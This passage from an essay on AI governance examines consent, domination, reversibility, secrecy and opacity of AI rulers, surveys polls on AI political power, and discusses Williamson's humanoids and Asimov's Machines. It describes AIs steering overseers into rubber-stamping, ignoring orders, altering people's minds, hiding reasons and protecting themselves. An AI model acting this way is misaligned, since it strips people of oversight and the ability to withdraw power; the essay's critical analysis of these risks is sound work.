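Adelstein appeals to something like idealised consent. He imagines a person about to drink a liquid that she doesn't know is poisoned. She would not want it if she knew more, so she already has a reason not to drink it. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. If people would pursue an aim after more reflection, they have a reason to pursue it now.
2. If there are moral truths, people would care about them after ideal reflection.
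3. So people have a reason to pursue the moral truths that a reflective AI discovers, even if these seem alien to them.

Adelstein considers an environmentalist who wants to protect nature and does not care whether some other aim is morally better. He thinks she should revise her preferences, since a moral truth is by definition worth caring about. He also thinks few people believe in moral truths without wanting to follow them.

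The poison example gives his argument less support than it needs. The AI-written critique on Forethought's site points out that learning about the poison does not change what the drinker ultimately wants, which is to stay alive. Moral reflection, however, might change a person's ultimate aims. If the old man in the drought town would stop caring about his late wife's roses after a year of philosophy, he may fairly ask why that later self should decide what happens to the roses now.

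Adelstein can answer that ideal reflection only helps people notice what is already good. This makes his argument more coherent, but the justification then rests on moral truth, and the person's idealised consent adds very little. According to Forethought's summary of his interview with Fin Moorhouse, he leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, and expects the two to converge. If they didn't, AIs told to do what is objectively good would impose a future that people would reject even after ideal reflection.

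Isaiah Berlin described where this kind of reasoning can lead in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He accepted that it can sometimes be justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as better health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that their "real" selves already want it, so nobody is coercing them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation". A ruler who believes it can ignore what people say and still claim to be carrying out their will. When a thirsty resident protests, the administrator can treat her protest as a sign that she hasn't reflected enough, so nothing she says can count as a refusal.

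Adelstein replies that people have a reason to accept the AI's conclusions, which is a weaker claim than that the AI may force them to. He hopes the handover will happen through votes, deals or gradual acceptance, and he would rely only on careful reflection by AIs with proven philosophical skill. An AI's predictions could also be tested, whereas the rulers Berlin feared had no evidence about anyone's real self. The town could give 200 residents a weekend with the arguments on both sides and see whether they reach the conclusions the administrator predicted.

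Defenders of Berlin's view can answer that the result would depend on who chose the arguments. An AI that is good at persuasion could make its own predictions come true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that different ways of idealising a person can lead to different values, with no neutral way to choose between them. The woman who begs for water might endorse the limit after a week studying hydrology but reject it after a week on the dialysis ward.

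*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an AI could use predictions about what people would want on reflection without overriding them. In an imagined exchange, a person tells an AI that he prefers option A to option B. The AI offers to make A final at once, but adds that on reflection he would probably want to read a certain essay first. When he asks how far this would manipulate him, the AI reports that an official manipulation score would rise from 14.61 to 14.63, against a limit of 50. It also says that it had to pick the essay from a fixed list of 10 million. This limits how precisely it can tailor the essay to him, because picking one item from such a list takes about 23 bits of information (2²³ is roughly 8 million). He then decides to read it. The scores are invented, and nobody yet knows how to measure manipulation so finely,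 but the person still makes the choice, which answers most of Berlin's objection.

### The kindly master

A ruler could respect everything people say they want and still have too much power over them. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Philip Pettit describes an image the Romans used, of a slave whose master is "very kindly, gentle". The slave can do as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it.

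According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Anyone who has the power to do this at will dominates the chooser when that power affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets him talk. In Pettit's view, the worker has latitude but not freedom of speech.

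Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of someone's power to interfere. A resident whose valve has never closed still has good reason to be polite to the administrator. So on Pettit's account, an AI ruler dominates people if nothing outside it controls how it uses its power, even if it never interferes unjustly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws the same conclusion about a perfectly benevolent superintelligence whose decisions citizens cannot effectively contest.

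The philosopher Niko Kolodny, as Pettit describes his view, instead holds that the main evil of unequal power is being another person's inferior, and that only human beings can stand in that relation. On this view, a state can make people inferior only because its decisions are other people's decisions. An AI ruler that no person controls would therefore make no one inferior, although Kolodny accepts that being under an "alien power" may also be objectionable. This point in favour of AI rulers fails if a company's engineers can rewrite the administrator, because the residents are then under the engineers' power.

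Another reply is that domination matters less than how freely people can live. A commenter on Forethought's site suggests that people under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" might have more control over their own lives than people do today, since hardly anyone now has influence over the biggest political decisions. Pettit can answer that a citizen with one vote in millions can also appeal to the courts and vote again at the next election, while the emperor's subjects depend entirely on his staying kind.

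Even if the emperor were certain to stay kind, the two sides would disagree. Someone who cares only about how well lives go would see no loss, whereas Pettit would say that the subjects are unfree. In practice nobody can be certain of this kindness, so both sides have reason to want checks, but someone who cares only about welfare would give them up for a large enough gain.

### Exit, courts, elections and a veto

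Pettit thinks that a state can govern without dominating its citizens. To do so, it must not be able to trap them, so they need a right to leave. It must not be able to treat individuals however it likes, so it needs general, stable laws and independent courts. And it must not be able to impose whatever laws it likes, so citizens need elections and ways to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. If these safeguards work, someone who loses out, for example because the state builds a prison near her home, has good reason to think she was unlucky and that the state wasn't hostile towards her.

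Each of these checks would be harder to apply to an AI ruler. A resident can escape the administrator by moving to the next town, but not if the same AI runs that town too. Bertram (2026) points out in *Into the darkness?* that no land remains outside states, so people who reject their rulers can no longer found communities beyond their reach, as escaped slaves once did. Pettit does not think that any one state dominates people just because everyone has to live under some state. But the choice between states gives people some protection only while those states have different rulers.

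An AI may well be better than officials at treating similar cases alike. But if it also interprets the rules and can change them, people also depend on its discretion for consistent treatment. The town would need a separate court that could order a valve opened, and a plumber with a key to carry out the order.

Elections help if voters can replace the ruler, but they would help humans much less under Adelstein's proposal to give digital minds the vote. In a town with 1,000 human voters and 99,000 digital ones, the humans would cast one per cent of the votes. The town would still pass Kolodny's formal test of equal influence, under which each vote must be equally likely to decide the result if every pattern of other votes is equally likely. The test takes no account of how people really vote, and Pettit notes that even a permanent minority can have equal influence in this sense. His own test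 is stricter, because it requires that the losers have reason to put their losses down to bad luck. The humans would have little reason to do so if the digital minds had no use for drinking water and outvoted them on it every year.

Protesters need to be able to organise. Bertram fears that states will use AI to analyse citizens' messages as they write them, and to arrest people before they can act together. He also says a house's smart devices might reveal even a refugee hidden in the basement. He is writing about human governments, but an AI ruler could do the same, and the drought administrator already reads every water meter.

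People can keep a legal veto over AIs but stop using it. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of handoff to AIs*, distinguishes trust-handoff, in which people rely on AIs not to harm them although the AIs could, from decision-handoff, in which AIs make the decisions, or make them in effect while a human approves whatever they suggest. He describes a fictional committee with legal authority over an army of superintelligences. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and it eventually agreed. By the time the AIs negotiate a complex treaty with China, the committee no longer objects to anything. From outside, nobody could tell whether the AIs had been right every time or were just very persuasive.

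Rost considers why such checks might fail together. Voters, judges and auditors can normally correct one another's mistakes, but all of them need to be able to tell when the ruler has done something wrong. If its reasoning is far beyond what any human can follow, they all lose that ability at once. Rost concludes that better institutions could probably limit what an AI ruler decides and help society cope when it fails, but that preventing domination by a permanently superior ruler needs new political theory. That may be too pessimistic for limited cases, since residents can tell when their taps are dry even if they can't check every step of the administrator's reasoning.

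### Should a handover be reversible?

A right to take power back would be the most direct check on AI rule, but writers on handing power to AI disagreed in 2026 about whether people should keep one. Forethought's summary of the interview describes giving up that right as a decision to "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did.

Adelstein says an early handover should include a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, by which humans could resume control. But he rejects the argument that people should delay handover because it may be irreversible. He says human control can also have irreversible results, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doubts that keeping human control, with the option of a later handover, is safer than an early handover that humans may reverse.

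He is right that waiting has risks of its own. But as long as humans are in charge, they can hand over power whenever they choose. Once AIs are in charge, a convention can return power to humans only if the AIs obey its decision or somebody can make them. The AI-written critique on Forethought's site calls reversibility "illusory" for this reason, at least once AIs are much more intelligent than people and control the infrastructure.

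*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* is more hopeful, and suggests four reasons why AIs might give power back:

- They conclude that the handover was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people agreed to it.
- They have achieved a limited goal, such as ending an immediate danger of extinction.
- They could get further only by becoming more capable, and cannot make sure that they would still be trustworthy.
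- They realise that they have the wrong values, but are honest enough to step down.

It concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions during a handover. The advice is sensible, but in all four cases the AIs decide whether to return power, so returning it would be a gift, as when the kindly master frees his slave. People would have a right to withdraw only if they could do so even when the AIs thought they shouldn't.

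One commenter on the post argues that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because people would lose the skill to run them. People learn to judge decisions mainly by thinking up options, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice themselves, which is different from reviewing an AI's proposals. They might not notice the decline, since a reviewer can still sound competent for years. Keeping people in practice also looks more wasteful as the AIs perform better.

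The drought town could deal with this by having the council run the water supply by hand for one week in every eight, with the administrator only advising. The council would probably make more mistakes that week, but for a reservoir that seems acceptable in exchange for keeping the right to withdraw. It is much harder to see how people could practise running a world economy, or a defence against threats that move faster than they can think, and those are the decisions Adelstein most wants AIs to make.

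### Ruling by hidden principles

People can give or withdraw consent only if they know what the ruler is doing. Utilitarians have sometimes argued that it is better for people not to know. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick reasoned that an act may do good only if it is kept secret, because others who learned of it would copy it or lose faith in a useful rule. The greatest total welfare might then require an enlightened few to follow principles they do not teach to everyone else. He added that they should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

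Suppose the drought town bans baths, but the administrator secretly allows one 100-litre bath a day in each of ten homes where somebody is dying. These baths use one per cent of the daily supply of 100,000 litres. If the administrator announced the exception, 200 households would claim it and use 20 per cent. Secrecy lets the administrator comfort the dying while taking very little water from everyone else.

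Bernard Williams named this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a British colonial governor. He meant that an elite manages a population by principles the population doesn't share and could not discuss. Other philosophers have made publicity a condition of just rule. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. John Rawls required that everybody be able to know the principles of justice and accept them as the basis of their society.

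The requirement applies to principles, not to every fact. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they know the trial works this way and have agreed to it. Similarly, the administrator can keep tonight's meter inspections secret if everyone knows it does surprise inspections. It could also announce that it makes a few compassionate exceptions without saying who receives them, although this might bring back some of the false claims.

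Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). If consequences decide what is right, and doing something secretly has different consequences from doing it openly, then some acts may be right only if they stay secret. They see no reason to treat publicity as a requirement of morality itself. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* (2009) contains a mild example of how the best standard to teach may differ from the one a utilitarian believes. He says openly that he thinks well-off people ought to give away a great deal, but that he recommends a lower public standard because asking for too much might lead people to give less.

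Their defence is hard to fault as an account of what utilitarianism implies. It is much less persuasive as advice to a ruler. Suppose the secret baths add 20 units of welfare if nobody finds out, and discovery would cost the town 1,000 units because residents would stop believing the administrator's figures. If ℓ is the chance of discovery, secrecy is worth it only when

(1 − ℓ) × 20 > ℓ × 1,000,

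which means that ℓ must be below about 2 per cent. Human officials gossip, resign and write memoirs, so they can seldom count on such odds. This gives even a utilitarian government a reason to be open. An AI that reads the meters and also publishes the figures might keep the secret easily, as the Machines do for a time in Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict*. The better a ruler is at hiding things, the weaker that reason becomes.

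Secrecy also prevents others from correcting the ruler's mistakes, as it would if the administrator had overestimated the benefit of the baths. The Australian officials who left income averaging out of their proposal to Cabinet kept ministers from questioning the calculation that later produced the false debts. A utilitarian who takes this seriously will want a general rule against secret principles and be especially wary of a ruler that claims to have found a beneficial exception.

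### Decisions that nobody can follow

A ruler with no secrets can still be impossible to understand. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, distinguishes the worry that officials hide what their algorithms do from the worry that the algorithms are too complex to follow. He sees complexity as the main threat in government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy". People may hand more and more decisions to algorithms because the results are better, and end up under a government whose reasons they can neither assess nor dispute. He considers having humans review the decisions and improving people's own understanding, but doubts that either would be enough.

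Disclosure ends secrecy, but it does little to make a complex system understandable. Even if the administrator published every number in its model, a resident would still not know why she gets 88 litres when her neighbour gets 90. Rost distinguishes two ways this damages legitimacy. For Rawls, citizens need reasons they can understand. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that laws must come out of discussion among free and equal citizens, and an AI that works out the law by itself has not taken part in such a discussion. A clear explanation would therefore meet Rawls's requirement more easily than Habermas's.

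The town could also require rules simple enough for residents to follow, and accept slightly worse results. Players in Koster and colleagues' study made roughly this choice when they preferred a simple sharing rule to a trained planner that earned them a little more. This approach would not work for every decision, since some problems have no simple solution that is nearly as good.

The administrator might instead keep its complex method and attach a simple explanation to each decision. But a simple explanation can be false, in which case the administrator is still hiding its real reasons. Residents can test an explanation by using it to make predictions. If the administrator says that rations depend only on medical need and household size, a resident should be able to work out her neighbour's ration before he tells her what it is.

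## Would people accept rule by AI?

Residents might not want an AI to rule them even if they can check its explanations. The share of people in favour of giving AI political power has ranged from at most 13 per cent in one survey to 51 per cent in another. The surveys covered different countries and age groups, and they also asked different questions, some of which made it easier to say yes.

### Polls on giving AI political power

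IE University in Madrid ran two early polls. In 2019, 25 per cent of the Europeans it surveyed favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, 51 per cent of European respondents said they would cut the number of members in their national parliament and give those seats to an algorithm with access to their data.

This doesn't mean support doubled in two years, because the later question combined two proposals, and cutting the number of politicians is popular by itself. In Italy, 59 per cent supported the 2021 proposal, but about 70 per cent of voters had already backed a smaller parliament in a 2020 referendum that had nothing to do with AI.

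The best-known recent figure comes from a US poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports found that 41 per cent of likely voters under 40 would give an AI system control of most public policy (20 per cent were strongly in favour and 21 per cent somewhat). 49 per cent were opposed (34 per cent strongly and 15 per cent somewhat), and 10 per cent were not sure. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 people between 31 October and 2 November 2025 (*41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025).

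The pollsters first told respondents that progress in AI had led some people to suggest giving it a more influential role, and that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials, agencies and politicians. They then asked whether, if AI kept improving, respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give "an advanced AI system the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions".

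The introduction gives people only a reason to say yes. It mentions complaints about human officials, but not the mistakes AI systems make, who would build this one, or whether voters could take their power back. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question without the introduction, so its readers could not have noticed this. The newspaper also quoted Donald Kendal of Heartland, who attributed the results to young voters' belief that the current system is failing them. He may be right, but the 41 per cent figure is weak evidence for his explanation, because the pollsters had reminded people of their dissatisfaction just before asking.

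The Heartland Institute (2025) called the poll "shocking" in its press release. An organisation that wants to warn the public about a trend benefits from wording that makes the trend look large, although this doesn't prove that Heartland chose the wording for that reason. Rasmussen could have measured the introduction's effect by leaving it out for half of the sample. With about 750 people in each half, a difference of more than five percentage points would probably not have been due to chance. The Christian Post's *Survey* reports a margin of error of three points, which covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the effect of the wording.

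The poll also left out everyone aged 40 or over. Older people tend to be less willing to let AI make political decisions, at least in Britain and Japan, so a poll of all American voters would probably have found less support.

### Helping politicians or replacing them

Rasmussen asked only about AI that rules. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, also asked about AI that advises. In November 2024 they surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan, who rated each use of AI from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, used the same surveys to study support for AI that carries out administrative tasks. The average ratings were as follows:

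| Use of AI | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting members of parliament to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI or robots taking decisions for politicians. The average rating was 0.40 points above the minimum, so at most 13 per cent can have given a 4 or a 5, which are at least three points above it (0.40 / 3 ≈ 0.13).

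British respondents were almost as willing to let AI help politicians as to let it do complex administrative work, but their support fell by 0.72 points when AI made the decisions instead of politicians. In Japan, support fell by only 0.27 points. People in Britain therefore seem to distinguish much more sharply than people in Japan between AI that advises politicians and AI that rules.

Part of the gap could come from the wording. The item about helping politicians described a benefit, "better decisions", while the item about replacing them described none and mentioned robots, which some people may find sillier or more frightening than software. But apart from translation, the wording was the same in both countries, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger in Britain. Support for having AI help politicians was also modest, and almost half of the British respondents gave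 it the lowest rating.

Pickering and colleagues also found that British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps politicians but less favourable to AI that replaces them, so graduates were not simply more enthusiastic about technology. In both countries, people who said AI scared them were less supportive of either use.

General distrust of government does not seem to be enough to make people want an AI ruler. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI take political decisions. In Britain, trust in government made no significant difference to support for replacing politicians, though people who trusted it more were keener on AI that helps politicians. Kendal's explanation implies that support for replacing politicians should be highest among people who trust the government least, and this may still be true of young Americans.

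### Preferring an AI to the other party

Distrust of whoever is in office may have a bigger effect. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States on whether an AI should set the base interest rate instead of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. President Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and President Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell supporters of either party that Powell was their own party's choice or the other party's.

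People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they learned that the other party's president had appointed Powell. *Ad Machina* estimates that coming to see him as the other side's appointee raised support for AI by over 45 per cent. The estimate applies to people whose view of Powell was changed by the researchers' information, so the effect on the average participant was smaller. For example, if support in a survey rose by four percentage points overall, but the information changed only a fifth of participants' views, the effect on that fifth would be 20 points.

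Setting interest rates is an unusual case because American voters already leave it to unelected experts. People might react differently to an AI that set taxes or decided whether to go to war, because it would take those decisions away from people they had elected. Still, the experiment suggests that some support for AI rule is really opposition to a particular human ruler.

### Efficient service and the sense of control

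People who want better public services may welcome AI for another reason. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom who read about the handling of tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each of the three, they read one of these versions, picked at random:

- Human officials do the work.
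- An AI system does it, with benefits such as faster decisions and lower costs.
- The AI has the same benefits, but the state has become dependent on it and could hardly go back to human officials.
- The AI has the same benefits, but people have little chance of successfully challenging its decisions.
- The AI has the same benefits, but nobody can tell how it reaches its decisions.

When people read only about the AI's benefits, they trusted the government more than when they read about human officials (3.71 versus 3.21 on a seven-point scale). But their sense of having lost control also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14, even though the description mentioned no problems with the AI.

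Describing the AI's problems had much larger effects. In those versions, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and trust in government fell below its level under human officials. When the state depended on the AI, 82 per cent of answers were on the "lost control" side of the scale, compared with 45 per cent under human officials. Depending on the problem described, between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

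The finding about trust is weaker than it looks because one of the two questions measuring trust was whether people could rely on the government to make "quick and good decisions", and they had just read that the AI made decisions quickly. The tax and welfare descriptions also compared slow officials who made mistakes with an AI that had no stated faults. A version with fast, accurate officials would have shown whether people liked the AI itself or just the better service.

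The descriptions of the problems were loaded against the AI. The tax version about challenging decisions ends by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and in the one about dependence, the AI has already made mistakes that nobody could trace. People may have reacted to the angry language or the mistakes as well as to the loss of control.

The version about challenging tax decisions comes closest to describing an AI ruler. Officials still sign every assessment, but after staff cuts they approve most of them without checking. The AI also handles the first objection, so a taxpayer must go to court to get a human to look at the case. A government could truthfully say that a human signs every decision, but participants who learned how the system worked in practice did not find the signature very reassuring. Surveys on whether people accept AI "with human oversight" may therefore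 overstate support for systems in which the oversight is only a formality.

Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI in government could suffer "failure by success". Early improvements would make people more willing to accept AI, so governments would use it more widely, and the public would then notice how hard it is to understand, challenge or replace. Their experiment is consistent with this prediction but does not test it over time, because participants read about the benefits and the problems within a few minutes.

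### Trust in a utilitarian adviser

An AI ruler's moral principles could also affect whether people trust it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. The experiments were about advisers, not rulers, but the dilemmas included the kind of trade-off that a ruler with a collective target would face.

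In the first experiment, 1,008 people read moral dilemmas and then saw advice from either human experts or AI systems. In some dilemmas, killing one person was the means of saving others, as when a man must smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with him. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with six patients to a room with one soldier. Utilitarian advisers recommended the sacrifice because it would "bring about better consequences overall", and non-utilitarian advisers rejected it because killing is wrong. The human and AI advisers gave their reasons in the same words.

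Participants in Myers and Everett's study trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when one person's death was the means of saving others. Disagreement with the advice explained part of this lower trust in utilitarian advisers. But when Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed, participants still trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

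The second experiment, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping strangers instead of people close to home. In one, a woman can spend a week building houses for people in need or stay with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. People again trusted the utilitarian advisers less. After adjusting for agreement, the difference disappeared in the dilemmas about helping strangers but remained in those about killing. In the killing dilemmas, the utilitarian human advisers lost more trust than the AI ones.

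One possible reason is that people expected the AI to be utilitarian anyway. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the last experiment, 377 people saw four unnamed advisers' answers to a dilemma in which a gunman offers to spare everyone else in a building if one employee kills another. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent chose the one that always recommended the killing, about twice the share expected by chance. Myers and Everett did not test where this expectation comes from, so it could come partly from films and novels.

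The same people put the most trust in the adviser that always refused to kill one person to save others. They trusted it more than an adviser that refused to kill one person to save five but agreed to do it to save a thousand. People may therefore trust an AI ruler less if it weighs welfare carefully and changes its answer when the numbers change. This also gives a utilitarian ruler a reason to hide its principles. Myers and Everett warn that the advice people trust is not necessarily good advice, and that developers might avoid utilitarian principles just to make their systems more popular.

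These findings may not fully apply to rulers, because people may want different things from a ruler than from an adviser. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment on trust in political leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic, with about 23,000 people in 22 countries. Leaders lost trust if they supported harming some people for the greater good, for example by making everyone carry a tracing device. But they gained trust if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. A drought administrator might also gain trust by treating every household impartially, and lose it by cutting off a patient's water to save more for everyone else.

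People might give an AI ruler less credit for good decisions than they would give a human one. When study participants agreed with an AI's advice, they were less confident that they would agree with its next piece of advice than when they agreed with a human adviser. An AI administrator that handled one drought well might therefore have to handle several more before residents trusted it as much as they would trust a competent human council.

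### Working for an algorithm

Most of these studies asked people to imagine AI making decisions, but Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had an algorithm make real decisions about people's work. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), they randomly gave more than 1,500 Americans doing paid online tasks either a human manager or an algorithmic one. The manager's decisions sometimes went against the workers' preferences. Weeks later, the researchers asked the workers about the use of AI in areas such as policing, welfare and education.

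Having an algorithm as a manager significantly affected workers' satisfaction and performance, but it did not noticeably change their views on AI in government, whether their experience was good or bad. Expert commentary about AI, which some of them read, did change those views. Workers who read about benefits such as accuracy and consistency became more favourable to AI in government, including some who had started out sceptical, while those who read about risks such as racial bias became less favourable. The changes were still measurable days later.

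Living under an AI ruler might still change people's minds, even though working under an algorithm in the study did not. An algorithm that hands out a few online tasks has little power over a worker, who can easily find other work, and she may see no connection between that job and the way the state decides who gets welfare. The study is more informative about how easily public opinion moves. King's College London sensibly presents this as a reason for public education, but a government could also win approval for an AI ruler by publicising its accuracy and saying little about its faults.

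### Approval and consent

Nobody in these studies lived under an AI ruler, and a person who tells a pollster that she supports one gives up nothing. She might change her mind after it first cuts her ration, or she might get used to it and trust it more. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because they measured reactions over minutes or weeks and didn't change participants' political rights.

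Approval in a poll is also much weaker than consent, which has to be free, informed and given to a particular arrangement. The young Americans who supported AI rule did not know which system would rule them, what it would aim for or how they could remove it. Even if they had known this, their consent would not have covered the 49 per cent who opposed it.

Support that depends on who is in office is an especially poor basis for a permanent handover. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 60 per cent of the party out of power and 30 per cent of the party in power support AI rule. A poll would find 45 per cent in favour. If the parties changed places at the next election and their levels of support switched too, a second poll would also find 45 per cent, even though at most 30 per cent of the population had supported AI rule both times.

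A trial would give better evidence than a poll. The drought town could ask which streets were willing to try the administrator, randomly assign half of them to it for a summer, and leave the rest under the council. If any street could return to the council at the end of each month, the number that stayed would indicate how many residents accepted the administrator's decisions after living with them. But it would only show that they accepted a ruler they could dismiss. The town could not test an irreversible handover this way, because the streets could not leave.

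## Fictional AI rulers that protect people against their will

A novelist can describe life under an AI ruler that nobody can dismiss, which a town can't test in a trial. The rulers in the stories below mean well, and most of them keep people safe. Some fail to achieve their own goals, while others achieve them and fail only in the judgment of a reader who is appalled by the result.

### The humanoids

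Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" first appeared in the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Its protagonist, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town, where he finds a new shop run by sleek black robots called humanoids. A single computer on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people "and guard men from harm".

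The humanoids take over mainly through commerce. They offer every home a free trial and ask owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. One of his salesmen quits because his humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, a humanoid tells him this is impossible under the Prime Directive. Another stops him for running a red light. It doesn't punish him but explains that humanoids will soon drive every car, and that nobody will need police once humanoids supervise everyone completely.

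The Directive contains two orders, which conflict whenever someone wants to do something risky. A ruler that cared about both the value of an activity and its risk would allow it whenever the value to the person outweighed the risk. The humanoids in effect ignore the value and allow only activities with almost no risk. People may play cards or walk in the park while the humanoids watch. Most active sports and laboratory science are forbidden as too dangerous.

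Underhill learns this from his wife's lodger, Sledge, who invented the humanoids. Sledge tells his story in a passage that Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*. His discoveries in physics had led to a war that ruined his planet, so he built machines to save people from themselves and made sure that no politician or general could change the machines' orders.

Years later a man broke into Sledge's office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away and operated on him. Afterwards he lay in bed grinning, said how much he liked the humanoids, and couldn't remember why he had come. The humanoids told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy. Sledge then tried to rewrite the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they wanted to, but the humanoids stopped him. He had given himself immunity by ordering them never to touch him or restrict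 his freedom unless he asked, but they ignored this order once he threatened the Directive.

Sledge tries to destroy Wing IV with a new weapon and fails. The humanoids then operate on him too, and say a brain tumour caused his opposition, according to Writing Atlas's plot summary of *With Folded Hands*. He wakes up delighted with them. Underhill, terrified, assures his own humanoid that everything is wonderful and that it won't have to operate on him.

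The humanoids plainly fail to obey, but whether they otherwise meet their own standard depends partly on what counts as harm and happiness. They prevent injuries, and on the pleasure account of welfare their patients may be doing very well. On the preference account, the surgery gives people what they want only by changing what they want. On an objective list that includes knowledge and achievement, the humanoids have done enormous harm. They fail Underhill on all three accounts, but they may never find out, because he has a strong reason to say he is happy.

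In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson traces the story to the atomic bomb and to his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of scorpions and mountain lions that she kept him in a crib too long. He says this left him with a "distrust of benevolent protection". His mother had good reason, since there were scorpions on the floor and a baby can't weigh the risk of a sting. The humanoids treat adults the same way, which is hard paternalism whenever the adults know the risk and accept it. In the same interview, Williamson also says that total freedom can be as destructive as total control. He told another interviewer that the humanoids were a metaphor for a society that uses technology to restrict individuals more and more (Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*).

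Williamson continued the story in a novel, *The Humanoids*. He told McCaffery that he had planned a tragic ending, told from the viewpoint of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He said that no two of about 50 newspaper reviews gave the same interpretation of the published ending. Kirkus Reviews found the novel more hopeful than the original story. The disagreement is understandable because people who had come to see that the humanoids were right might say the same things as people whose minds the humanoids had altered. A ruler that can alter its subjects' minds therefore can't cite their later approval as evidence of consent.

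### Asimov's Machines

Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* presents Williamson's story as an example of science-fiction authors answering one another. The obvious candidate for the other author is Isaac Asimov, who had published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. This second part is very close to the humanoids' order to guard people. Asimov's robots rarely take it as far as the humanoids do, mostly because they don't count every risk as harm.

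In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines run the world's economy. By 2052 they have ended famine, waste and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) recounts. Then small things go wrong. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a Mexican canal two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the mercury mines of Almadén and layoffs at a hydroponics plant. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks the Machines why, and they reply that the matter "admits of no explanation". People can't check the Machines independently either, since earlier computers helped design them (Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*).

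Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* summarises her theory that they disturb the economy just enough to remove threats such as the Society's members. For example, an engineer on the canal loses his post and can no longer do damage. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from each human being to humanity as a whole. If people would suffer without them, the Machines have to protect themselves first.

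Formally, the Machines only advise, because an executive can ignore their instructions. Calvin explains that ignoring them doesn't change the result, because the Machines treat disobedience as more data, predict it, and adjust their next answers so that the economy still ends up where they planned.

Demoting the engineer isn't paternalism, since nobody claims it is good for him. It is a sacrifice of one person's interests for other people, and the Machines hide their reasons, as in Government House utilitarianism. The sacrifice is small, but the reasoning permits much larger ones. Suppose losing his post costs the engineer 10 units of welfare and lowers the chance of an economic collapse by one in a million. If a collapse would cost each of 3 billion people 10 units, the expected gain is

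10⁻⁶ × 3 × 10⁹ × 10 = 30,000 units.

A gain of that size would offset the harm of ruining 3,000 careers. The Machines demote only a few people because they expect this to be enough.

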